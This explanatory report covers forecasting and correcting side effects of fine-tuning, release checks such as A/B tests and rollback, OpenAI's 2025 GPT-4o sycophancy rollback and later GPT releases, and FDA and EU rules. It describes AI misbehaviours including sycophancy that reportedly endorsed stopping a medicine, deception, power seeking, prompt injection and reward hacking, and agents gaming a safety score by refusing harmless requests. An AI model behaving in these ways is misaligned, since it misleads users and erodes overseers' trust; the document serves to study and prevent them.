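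Predicting the size of a shift is harder than ranking examples. The method in *From Data to Behavior* averages the activations that the training data produce, adds them to the untrained model while it runs, and counts how often the behaviour appears. In one test, the data contained a bias towards pandas that a keyword search did not detect. The method predicted that the model would show the bias 23.2% of the time, but the trained model showed it 63.4% of the time, so such a forecast can warn of a bias but is not a useful estimate of its size.

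Some of the changes fine-tuning causes have little to do with the content of the training data. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared 24 fine-tuned versions of one model, each trained for a different trait. All the versions shared about half of the average shift in activations, and those with opposite traits did not shift in opposite directions. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's preferences for certain animals rose and fell irregularly even when the training data carried no such preference. Developers therefore need to compare a fine-tuned model with both the original and a model trained on neutral data.

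### Asking a language model for the forecast

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts on a larger scale. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattery and deception. Forecasters had to predict whether a given kind of misbehaviour would increase by more than it does after harmless fine-tuning.

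Leading language models did poorly when asked directly, with AUCs between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is guesswork. Models that predicted the effects of training on themselves did no better, at 0.45. The researchers then built a forecaster that combines four numbers:

- how often this kind of misbehaviour increased in earlier fine-tuning runs
- how strongly the dataset pushes towards it, as judged by a language model that reads samples of the data
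- the dataset's strongest push towards any of the 16 kinds
- how often the model misbehaves in this way before training

A simple formula, fitted to results from 12 weaker models, weights these numbers and turns them into a probability. On five stronger models and new datasets, it reached an AUC of 0.80. On a test set with equal numbers of increases and non-increases, it was right 69.7% of the time.

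The formula relies almost entirely on the third number, which is the same for every kind of misbehaviour, so it is probably better at recognising a bad dataset than at predicting which fault it will cause. Chen, Lee and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from real training data. Models trained on the remaining data usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but in Petri's simulated conversations the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. All the fine-tuning datasets had about 1,000 examples, so the results may not apply to larger runs.

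### Steering during training

If a forecast shows that useful training data will also teach an unwanted trait, the developer can try to block the trait. In preventative steering, software adds the persona vector to the activations during fine-tuning, which makes the model show more of the trait, and stops adding it afterwards. Suppose the training replies have a flattery level of 5 and the model's own replies have a level of 2. If the vector supplies the missing 3, the model can match the training replies without changing its weights to produce more flattery. When the vector is removed after training, the model should return to about 2.

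In practice the trait only partly disappears. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that taught either flattery or hallucination (inventing facts). Without steering, the models then showed the trait in 89% to 100% of cases. The table gives results with the strongest steering and the share of harmful requests the models obeyed in a standard test.

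| Model and trait | Trait with steering | Harmful requests obeyed, no steering | Harmful requests obeyed, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, flattery | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, flattery | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, flattery | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

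Steering against hallucination affected responses to harmful requests much more than it affected hallucination. This change was an improvement, and may largely have reversed damage from the fine-tuning data, but testing only for hallucination and general knowledge would have missed it, since scores on a broad knowledge test hardly moved. The choice of safety test also matters. Steering the larger Qwen model against flattery slightly improved its results on a second safety test, but on a third it raised the share of unsafe requests the model obeyed from 42% to 59%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

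*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) applies the same idea with words. The developer adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts, then leaves it out after training. The method didn't significantly change scores on two knowledge tests. The models gave slightly more harmful answers in a safety test, but this difference wasn't significant either.

### Ten failures, corrected by automated researchers

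Developers still have to find training data and settings that work. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, had an AI agent do this for safety failures such as flattery and political bias. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten failures to correct in open-weight models with two to seven billion weights:

| Failure | What the model does |
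|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully for a needless advantage |
| Deception | Says under pressure what it knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Writes differently about people from different groups |
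| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Pursues a measure of success instead of what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read research papers, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received its scores on three to five tests. They could use fine-tuning, preference optimisation, steering or changes to how the model picks its words, and build their own training data. They could not use test questions or copy answers from Claude or any larger model.

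A method's score on each test is the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closes, so raising a result from 0.6 to 0.8 scores 0.5. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any test fails to improve. According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap by this measure. For all ten failures, they also improved results on a further test that the agents never saw.

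Sycophancy, the bank's problem, was at the bottom of that range. Supervised fine-tuning closed only 4.5% of the gap, even when the agents could generate any data they liked. They closed 18.7% when they could also train the model to match the word probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, for instance one given the question without the user's opinion. With no restrictions on the method, they reached 26.4%, mostly by steering the copy away from sycophancy first. Each variant ran only once, but the differences suggest that the bank's 2,000 good replies might achieve little on their own.

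A correction developed against a single test also carried over poorly to other tests. When agents working on prompt injection had only one test, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test and 2% on another, and it worsened results on a third test.

### How the study measured side effects

The researchers tested every method on 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 mathematics problems and 200 prompts with precise instructions, such as a required format. They rejected a method only if its margin of error on one of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. With so few questions, a method could score up to about 11 points lower than the original model and still pass.

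The ability to follow precise instructions fell in all ten corrected models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. No single drop was statistically significant, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be chance. Anthropic's summary says the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", which is too strong. The paper says they "largely" preserved capabilities. It was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but has since been retitled and now limits its claim to well-characterised failures.

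Another side effect, refusing harmless requests, appeared when agents spent a week correcting ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion weights. Refusing more was the easiest way to look safer, so the researchers rejected any version that refused harmless requests more often than the original model did. Of the 73 rejections, 69 were for this reason. The highest-scoring version overall scored 48 but failed this check, and the best version that passed scored only 21.6.

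### The comparison with human researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research. Each person had up to eight hours per idea, and the ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of work on average.

The authors caution that this is not a direct comparison. The human participants could not test and revise their ideas before submitting them, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts, so it is partly due to luck. The participants may also not represent the strongest researchers in the field. The authors think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine them.

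Anthropic's chart for deception makes Claude's advantage over humans look larger than it was. It shows Claude closing 85% of the gap and humans 20%, but the human figure is an average of six proposals. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one. Both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as when asked plainly.

### Fine-tuning or a single edit?

The agents' best method for reducing deception used simple facts about capitals, currencies and chemical symbols, along with general questions, but it also reduced deception in scenarios on other subjects. An edit to one fact can't do this, because it attaches the change to a particular name. Fine-tuning can also work for single facts, and in the realistic tests by Yang and colleagues, a restricted form of it held up much better than ROME over many edits.

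With fine-tuning, however, the developer knows less about what else will change. An editing formula can at least hold a sample of the model's other knowledge steady while calculating the new weights. The forecasts for fine-tuning cover only the kinds of misbehaviour somebody has listed, and a forecaster that is right about 70% of the time can't replace testing the finished model.

Carefully chosen examples can prevent some side effects. Of the methods the agents proposed, 55% used pairs of examples that differed in only one respect. The bank could write each conversation twice, once with a customer who is wrong about the mortgage and once with one who is right, so that the model learns to check the claim instead of contradicting everyone. It could also mix in ordinary requests with precise instructions, because all ten corrected models became worse at following such instructions. If the assistant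 still starts to argue with customers who are right, the bank can switch off the adapter while it writes better examples.

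## How is a changed model checked before release, and what have the checks missed?

Switching off an adapter helps only after someone notices a fault. To find faults before its customers do, the bank has to compare the corrected assistant with the one it replaces. It can do this on stored cases, in conversations with employees, on live questions, and finally with a small share of its customers.

### Comparing two versions on the same cases

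The comparison needs a fixed reference, so the bank keeps an exact copy of the old version, including its system prompt, filters and settings. A product's name isn't enough to identify the version. In August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of its models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna for everyday chat, but kept older versions in its coding product under the same names. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report on the new versions, distinguishes the old and new versions by month, as "July" and "August".

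Before testing, the bank writes down what should change, what should stay the same, and how much damage would stop the release. If it sets these limits after seeing the results, it will be tempted to choose limits that the new version meets. It then runs both versions on the same questions. In this invented example, the bank has fine-tuned its assistant to correct customers who are mistaken about their mortgages:

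| Type of question | Number | Right, old version | Right, new version | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer is wrong about the mortgage | 300 | 120 | 210 | 100 | 10 |
| Customer is right about the mortgage | 300 | 285 | 261 | 3 | 27 |
| Customer asks for a precise format | 200 | 180 | 168 | 6 | 18 |
| Anything else | 1,200 | 1,104 | 1,106 | 14 | 12 |
| All | 2,000 | 1,689 | 1,745 | 123 | 67 |

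Accuracy rises from 84.5% to 87.3%, and the correction works for most of the customers it was meant for. But the new version mishandles 27 customers who were right and whom the old version had answered properly. These negative flips are 9.5% of the old version's correct answers in that row.

To check whether a difference could be luck, the bank can look only at the answers that changed. If the update had no effect on customers who were right, each of the 30 changed answers would be as likely to be a fix as a break. In that case, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 3 to 27 would be about 1 in 120,000. For the precise formats, the equivalent chance for the 6 to 18 split is about 2%, which is suggestive but less certain because the bank searched through several rows. The 14 to 12 split in the last group is what chance alone would produce.

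Running the old version twice shows how many results to expect to flip just because the model chooses its words partly at random. Someone also has to read the answers that the change broke, because one answer telling a customer to stop paying her mortgage is worse than 20 answers in the wrong format.

Employees then talk to the new version freely. They can notice things nobody wrote a test for, such as a correct answer that sounds contemptuous.

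### Running the new version unseen

In shadow running, the software sends each live question to both versions. Customers see only the old version's answer, and the bank stores the new version's answer for comparison. This tests the new version on questions customers are asking now, without its bad answers hurting anyone. Deployment simulation, which replays past conversations, has a similar purpose, but shadow running also shows whether the new version is fast enough and works with the live database. Shadow running roughly doubles the computing cost while it lasts.

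Its main weakness is that customers never react to the new version. Suppose a customer misstates her interest rate, the old assistant agrees, and she thanks it. The new assistant would have corrected her, and she might have insisted she was right. The bank has a record of the correction but can't tell whether the new assistant would then have given in.

The lender can use shadow running to count how many decisions would change, and for which groups, but not to tell which version was right about the people it turned away. If the old network refuses an applicant whom the new one would approve, the applicant gets no loan, and the lender never learns whether he would have repaid it.

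If a model can take actions as well as write text, engineers must block or simulate the shadow version's actions. Otherwise, when a customer asks the assistant to pay a bill, the live and shadow versions might both pay it.

### A few customers first, and a way back

In a staged release, the bank gives the new version to a small share of customers, perhaps 1%, and increases the share only if the results stay within the limits. It should run an A/B test, choosing these customers at random and comparing them with customers who still have the old version during the same week. If it compared them with last month's customers, it could confuse an effect of the update with a change in what people ask.

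If something goes wrong, the bank rolls back, returning everyone to the old version. This is quick only if the old version is ready to run. The bank has to restore the old prompt and filters along with the old model, because employees may have reworded them to suit the new one. A rollback can't retract advice customers have already followed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran most of these checks on an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, but still had to withdraw the update within days because it made the model sycophantic. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. According to Infobae (2026), a Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine.

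OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, software scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and their weights affect how the finished model behaves.

The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of its users and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

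Invented numbers show how changes that are harmless separately can do this. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, and a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total score depends on the weights:

| Weight on main signal | Weight on user approval | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

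Suppose two changes each move 0.2 of the weight from the main signal to approval. The honest reply still scores higher than the flattering one after either change alone, but the flattering reply scores higher after both, so training starts to favour flattery. A test could reveal this only if it measured flattery in the model with both changes.

OpenAI tested the combined model on stored questions about mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results were generally good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. The small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. But nothing in the release process measured sycophancy, although employees had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

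The experts who tried the model by hand came closest to catching its sycophancy. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for it, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, but some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between those impressions and the good measurements. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

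The A/B test was poorly suited to settling the question, because people tend to like flattery, and a test that counts approval can record sycophancy as an improvement. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes a Stanford study, published in *Science* in March 2026, of 11 models including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When people described personal dilemmas, the models took their side 49% more often than other people did. The study's 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and came away more convinced that they themselves were right.

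### Four days from release to rollback

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI spent the next two days watching early use and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took around 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

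OpenAI did most of its monitoring after the update had reached all its users, then about 500 million a week. If it had paused the rollout at 1% of users for the weekend, about 5 million people would have had the sycophantic version. Complaints might have accumulated more slowly, but 5 million people would still have sent a great deal of feedback.

The company then promised to treat behaviour problems, such as hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a release, even when they are hard to measure and the A/B results look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to the release process, planned an extra trial phase for volunteers in some cases, and said it would give more weight to testers' impressions. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle, but it said it would now announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

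In a shorter post a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. It said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let them choose among several default personalities. That choice would help people who dislike the standard tone, but users who enjoy flattery have little reason to switch.

It's unclear whether the testers' unease should have stopped the release, because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If they often did, blocking a release every time would also stop many improvements. A more useful response is to turn the warning into a test. After a tester says that a model feels off, the developer can collect a few hundred conversations in which users are mistaken or looking for approval, and run both the old and new versions on them.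 This takes days rather than months, and it might have measured the problem before April 24.

### When two checks disagree

OpenAI's checks conflicted again in August 2026. One test uses simulated users to hold long, difficult conversations with a model about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and measures the share of replies that comply with OpenAI's policies. On self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the new model with real users. It released the model and said it would keep monitoring and investigate the difference.

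Both results could be accurate, because the simulated conversations are deliberately hard and a trial with real users can miss a rare failure. Suppose, hypothetically, that harmful replies about self-harm rose from 2 to 4 in every 100,000 conversations. A company would need more than a million conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. A finding of no increase is reassuring only if readers know how small an increase the trial could have detected, and the report doesn't give that figure.

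GPT-5.6 Sol also did worse than its predecessor on difficult prompts about gore and forbidden sexual content. OpenAI runs these tests without the filters used in the real product. There, it relies on a filter against graphic erotic content for everyone and further restrictions on both subjects for users it believes may be under 18.

The August report was also the first to include separate tests for teenagers. They use difficult cases derived from real conversations about self-harm, eating disorders, age-restricted goods, dangerous challenges, graphic violence and sexual content, and apply stricter standards than the tests for adults. OpenAI mentions gains on age-restricted subjects and sexual content, but no difference from the GPT-5.5 versions was statistically significant, so the tests give no clear evidence that the new models were safer or less safe for teenagers. A separate score is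 still useful because an average over all users could hide a fault that affects only teenagers.

OpenAI's October 7 safety report on the next versions, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), again has a section on users under 18. Other tests cover cases that users had flagged, whether the models obey restrictions, and whether they are deceptive when a search tool is broken. These tests cover many more kinds of behaviour than the ones that could block the GPT-4o update.

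### GPT-6 Luna and a cost that OpenAI had measured

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑6 Sol and Luna* describes GPT-6 Luna as one of two faster, cheaper models trained with methods similar to those used for the company's flagship, GPT-6 Astra. A version for everyday chat reached free ChatGPT users and subscribers to the low-cost Go plan on October 7, 2026. On October 29, OpenAI replaced it with a version meant to give more concise answers with less flattery. Tom's Guide notes that it also went to people who use ChatGPT without logging in, while Plus and Pro subscribers get it only after using up their GPT-6 message allowance.

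OpenAI published the costs on the same day, in an addendum to its safety report. As Infobae describes it, the new version made more factual errors than the October 7 version on all six measures, though fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. Scores on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, fell too. The table sets those results beside the August model's from the earlier report:

| | GPT-5.6 Luna, August | GPT-6 Luna, October 7 | GPT-6 Luna, October 29 |
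|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 53.3 | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard (harder questions) | 28.7 | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.8 | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional (for clinicians) | 44.1 | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| Average length of HealthBench answers, in characters | 1,567 | 3,361 | 2,970 |

Answers to health questions became about 12% shorter between October 7 and October 29, but they were still nearly twice as long as the August model's. Replies in ordinary conversations may have shrunk by more or less.

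A shorter answer could lose points just because it has room for fewer of the details that HealthBench rewards. To allow for this, OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. Its August report gives the main HealthBench adjustment for an answer of L characters:

adjusted score = raw score − 2.99 × (L − 2,000) / 500

If OpenAI used the same formula in October, the raw score fell 4.5 points, from about 58.5 to 54.0. Adjusting for length removes slightly more than half of that drop, leaving the published 2.2 points. So the health answers seem to have become somewhat worse as well as shorter.

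The factual errors support the same conclusion. In August, OpenAI used three sets of prompts and measured both the share of claims that were wrong and the share of replies with at least one wrong claim. That would make six measures, and the October addendum probably used the same ones. A shorter reply has fewer chances to contain an error. If 2% of claims are wrong, a reply with 20 claims has a 33% chance of including at least one error, and a reply 12% shorter has a 30% chance. An increase in the share of replies with errors, despite shorter replies, would mean that individual claims had become less reliable.

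On MentalHealthBench, a similar test, the score fell from 51.73 to 48.68. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty due to chance, was about 0.97 for the new version. If the old version's standard error was similar, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time.

Whether the update looks like an improvement depends on which earlier model it is compared with. Free users got a model that makes fewer factual errors than the one they had in August but scores about five points lower on HealthBench. It also did worse than the model from three weeks earlier on every published measure of factual accuracy and health. The August figures need some caution because OpenAI's test results for the same model can vary slightly between reports. But a developer that compares each version only with the previous one can accept many small losses without noticing how much they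 add up to.

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, nobody had measured the side effect, so OpenAI couldn't weigh it against the benefits. In October 2026, the checks did detect the errors and the lower health scores. OpenAI released the new version anyway, and it is an open question whether that was the right decision.

Outsiders can't easily judge that, because the addendum shows the factual error rates, in a chart without exact figures, but not the change in flattery. Infobae cites the AI news site Mixed, which pointed out that OpenAI's announcement includes no sample conversations and no comparison of how much the two versions flatter users. The loss in accuracy may be worth it if the new version is much less likely to approve of a dangerous decision, but probably isn't if the only change is that replies no longer start with "Great question!"

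OpenAI had other reasons to address ChatGPT's flattery. Tom's Guide reports that Arizona's attorney general had sued the company on October 14, accusing it of concealing features that make ChatGPT fawn on users and keep them on the platform.

Other updates have also had measured drawbacks. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that GPT-6.2, whose chat version dates from November 23, hallucinated less and better resisted attempts to get around its rules, but refused slightly more legitimate requests in a test with difficult prompts. OpenAI released it first to paying individuals and businesses, without a date for free users. This limits the number of people exposed to an unknown fault, but it is a poor substitute for releasing to a randomly chosen 1% of users, because free users may ask different questions and run into problems that subscribers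 did not.

Documentation sometimes comes out after the release. OpenAI updated GPT-5 on October 3, 2025, to respond better to people in distress, and published its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) on October 27. The addendum reports that the update, developed with more than 170 mental health experts, cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. If the results had been bad, people would have been using the model for more than three weeks before outsiders could find out.

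### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

A company that updates a chatbot can usually decide for itself how much loss is acceptable, but a medical device maker in the United States generally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This would be slow for software that its maker wants to retrain every few months.

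A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get approval for future changes together with the device. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over such plans in 2022, and the agency published its final guidance for AI software in December 2024. The plan has three parts:

| Part | What the manufacturer writes down | Invented example: software that predicts the risk of death from pneumonia |
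|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, in specific terms | Retrain once a year on records from additional hospitals |
| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release, with criteria for success | Test on patients kept out of training; the new version must not miss more deaths than the old one, overall or among asthmatics |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, separately and together, and how the protocol controls the risks | New hospitals may admit patients by different rules, so check each hospital separately |

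Under the plan, the manufacturer can release the retrained model without another submission, but only if the model meets the criteria. A new use, such as predicting the risk for children with software authorised for adults, would need its own review.

Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, was an early device with a plan for future changes. The software helps people without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart by showing them how to move the probe and when the image is good enough. The FDA's rule for such devices requires a protocol that defines how large a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and specifies the measurements, acceptance criteria and analysis methods for testing changes within its scope.

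Under the plan, developers set a limit before seeing the results instead of judging the results afterwards. Suppose a medical chatbot's plan required a HealthBench score of at least 50. An update that lowered the score from 50.4 to 48.2 would fail, even if it made the chatbot's tone more pleasant. But the plan can miss problems that its criteria don't cover. If nobody thinks to include sycophancy, a sycophantic update can pass, as one to GPT-4o did.

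A hospital can receive improvements sooner, and under the guidance manufacturers should tell users what has changed. The authorisation covers the manufacturer's changes and does not allow the hospital to redraw a risk curve itself. Patients have no say in the updates, but they gain some assurance that an outside body has examined the method of updating.

### Oversight and modification under the EU AI Act

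The European Union's AI Act covers changes to high-risk systems, which include software that assesses whether a person is creditworthy, so it would apply to the lender's network if the lender operated in the EU. Before using the network, the lender would have to check and document that it meets the Act's requirements. This procedure is called a conformity assessment, and for credit scoring the lender carries it out itself.

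A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The Act defines this as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation don't count, even if the system continues to learn while in use. As with the American plan, a developer that describes its updates beforehand can make them more easily. If the lender documents that it will retrain every January and how it will test the result, it can retrain without a new assessment, but it would need one to start using the network to screen job applicants.

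Under the same rule, an organisation that buys a high-risk system and substantially modifies it takes on the developer's duties in the Act. A bank that fine-tunes a purchased credit-scoring model would need to check whether its change counts as substantial.

Article 14 concerns people's control over a system while it runs. Developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, resist the tendency to trust it automatically, disregard or reverse a particular result, and stop it. Organisations that deploy the system must assign this work to people with suitable training and authority. Article 14 does not require a means of editing the model. An employee of the lender could therefore approve an applicant whom the network refused, but the network would still refuse the next similar applicant.

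These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring, but an amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), they will apply from December 2, 2027, to credit scoring, recruitment and other uses that the Act lists, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, which gives their owners a reason not to change them.

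Neither set of rules would ordinarily have covered the GPT-4o update. The FDA regulates software that its maker intends for medical use, and the EU doesn't automatically classify a general chatbot as a high-risk system, even if people ask it whether to stop taking their medicine.

The AI Act gives someone refused a loan a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, if the refusal has legal or similarly serious effects. An applicant might learn from it that applying online counted against him. He could use the explanation to contest the refusal, and a complaint might lead the lender to test how its network treats online applicants. But neither the AI Act nor the FDA's plan gives end users a right to edit the model, so the lender would still decide whether to change it.
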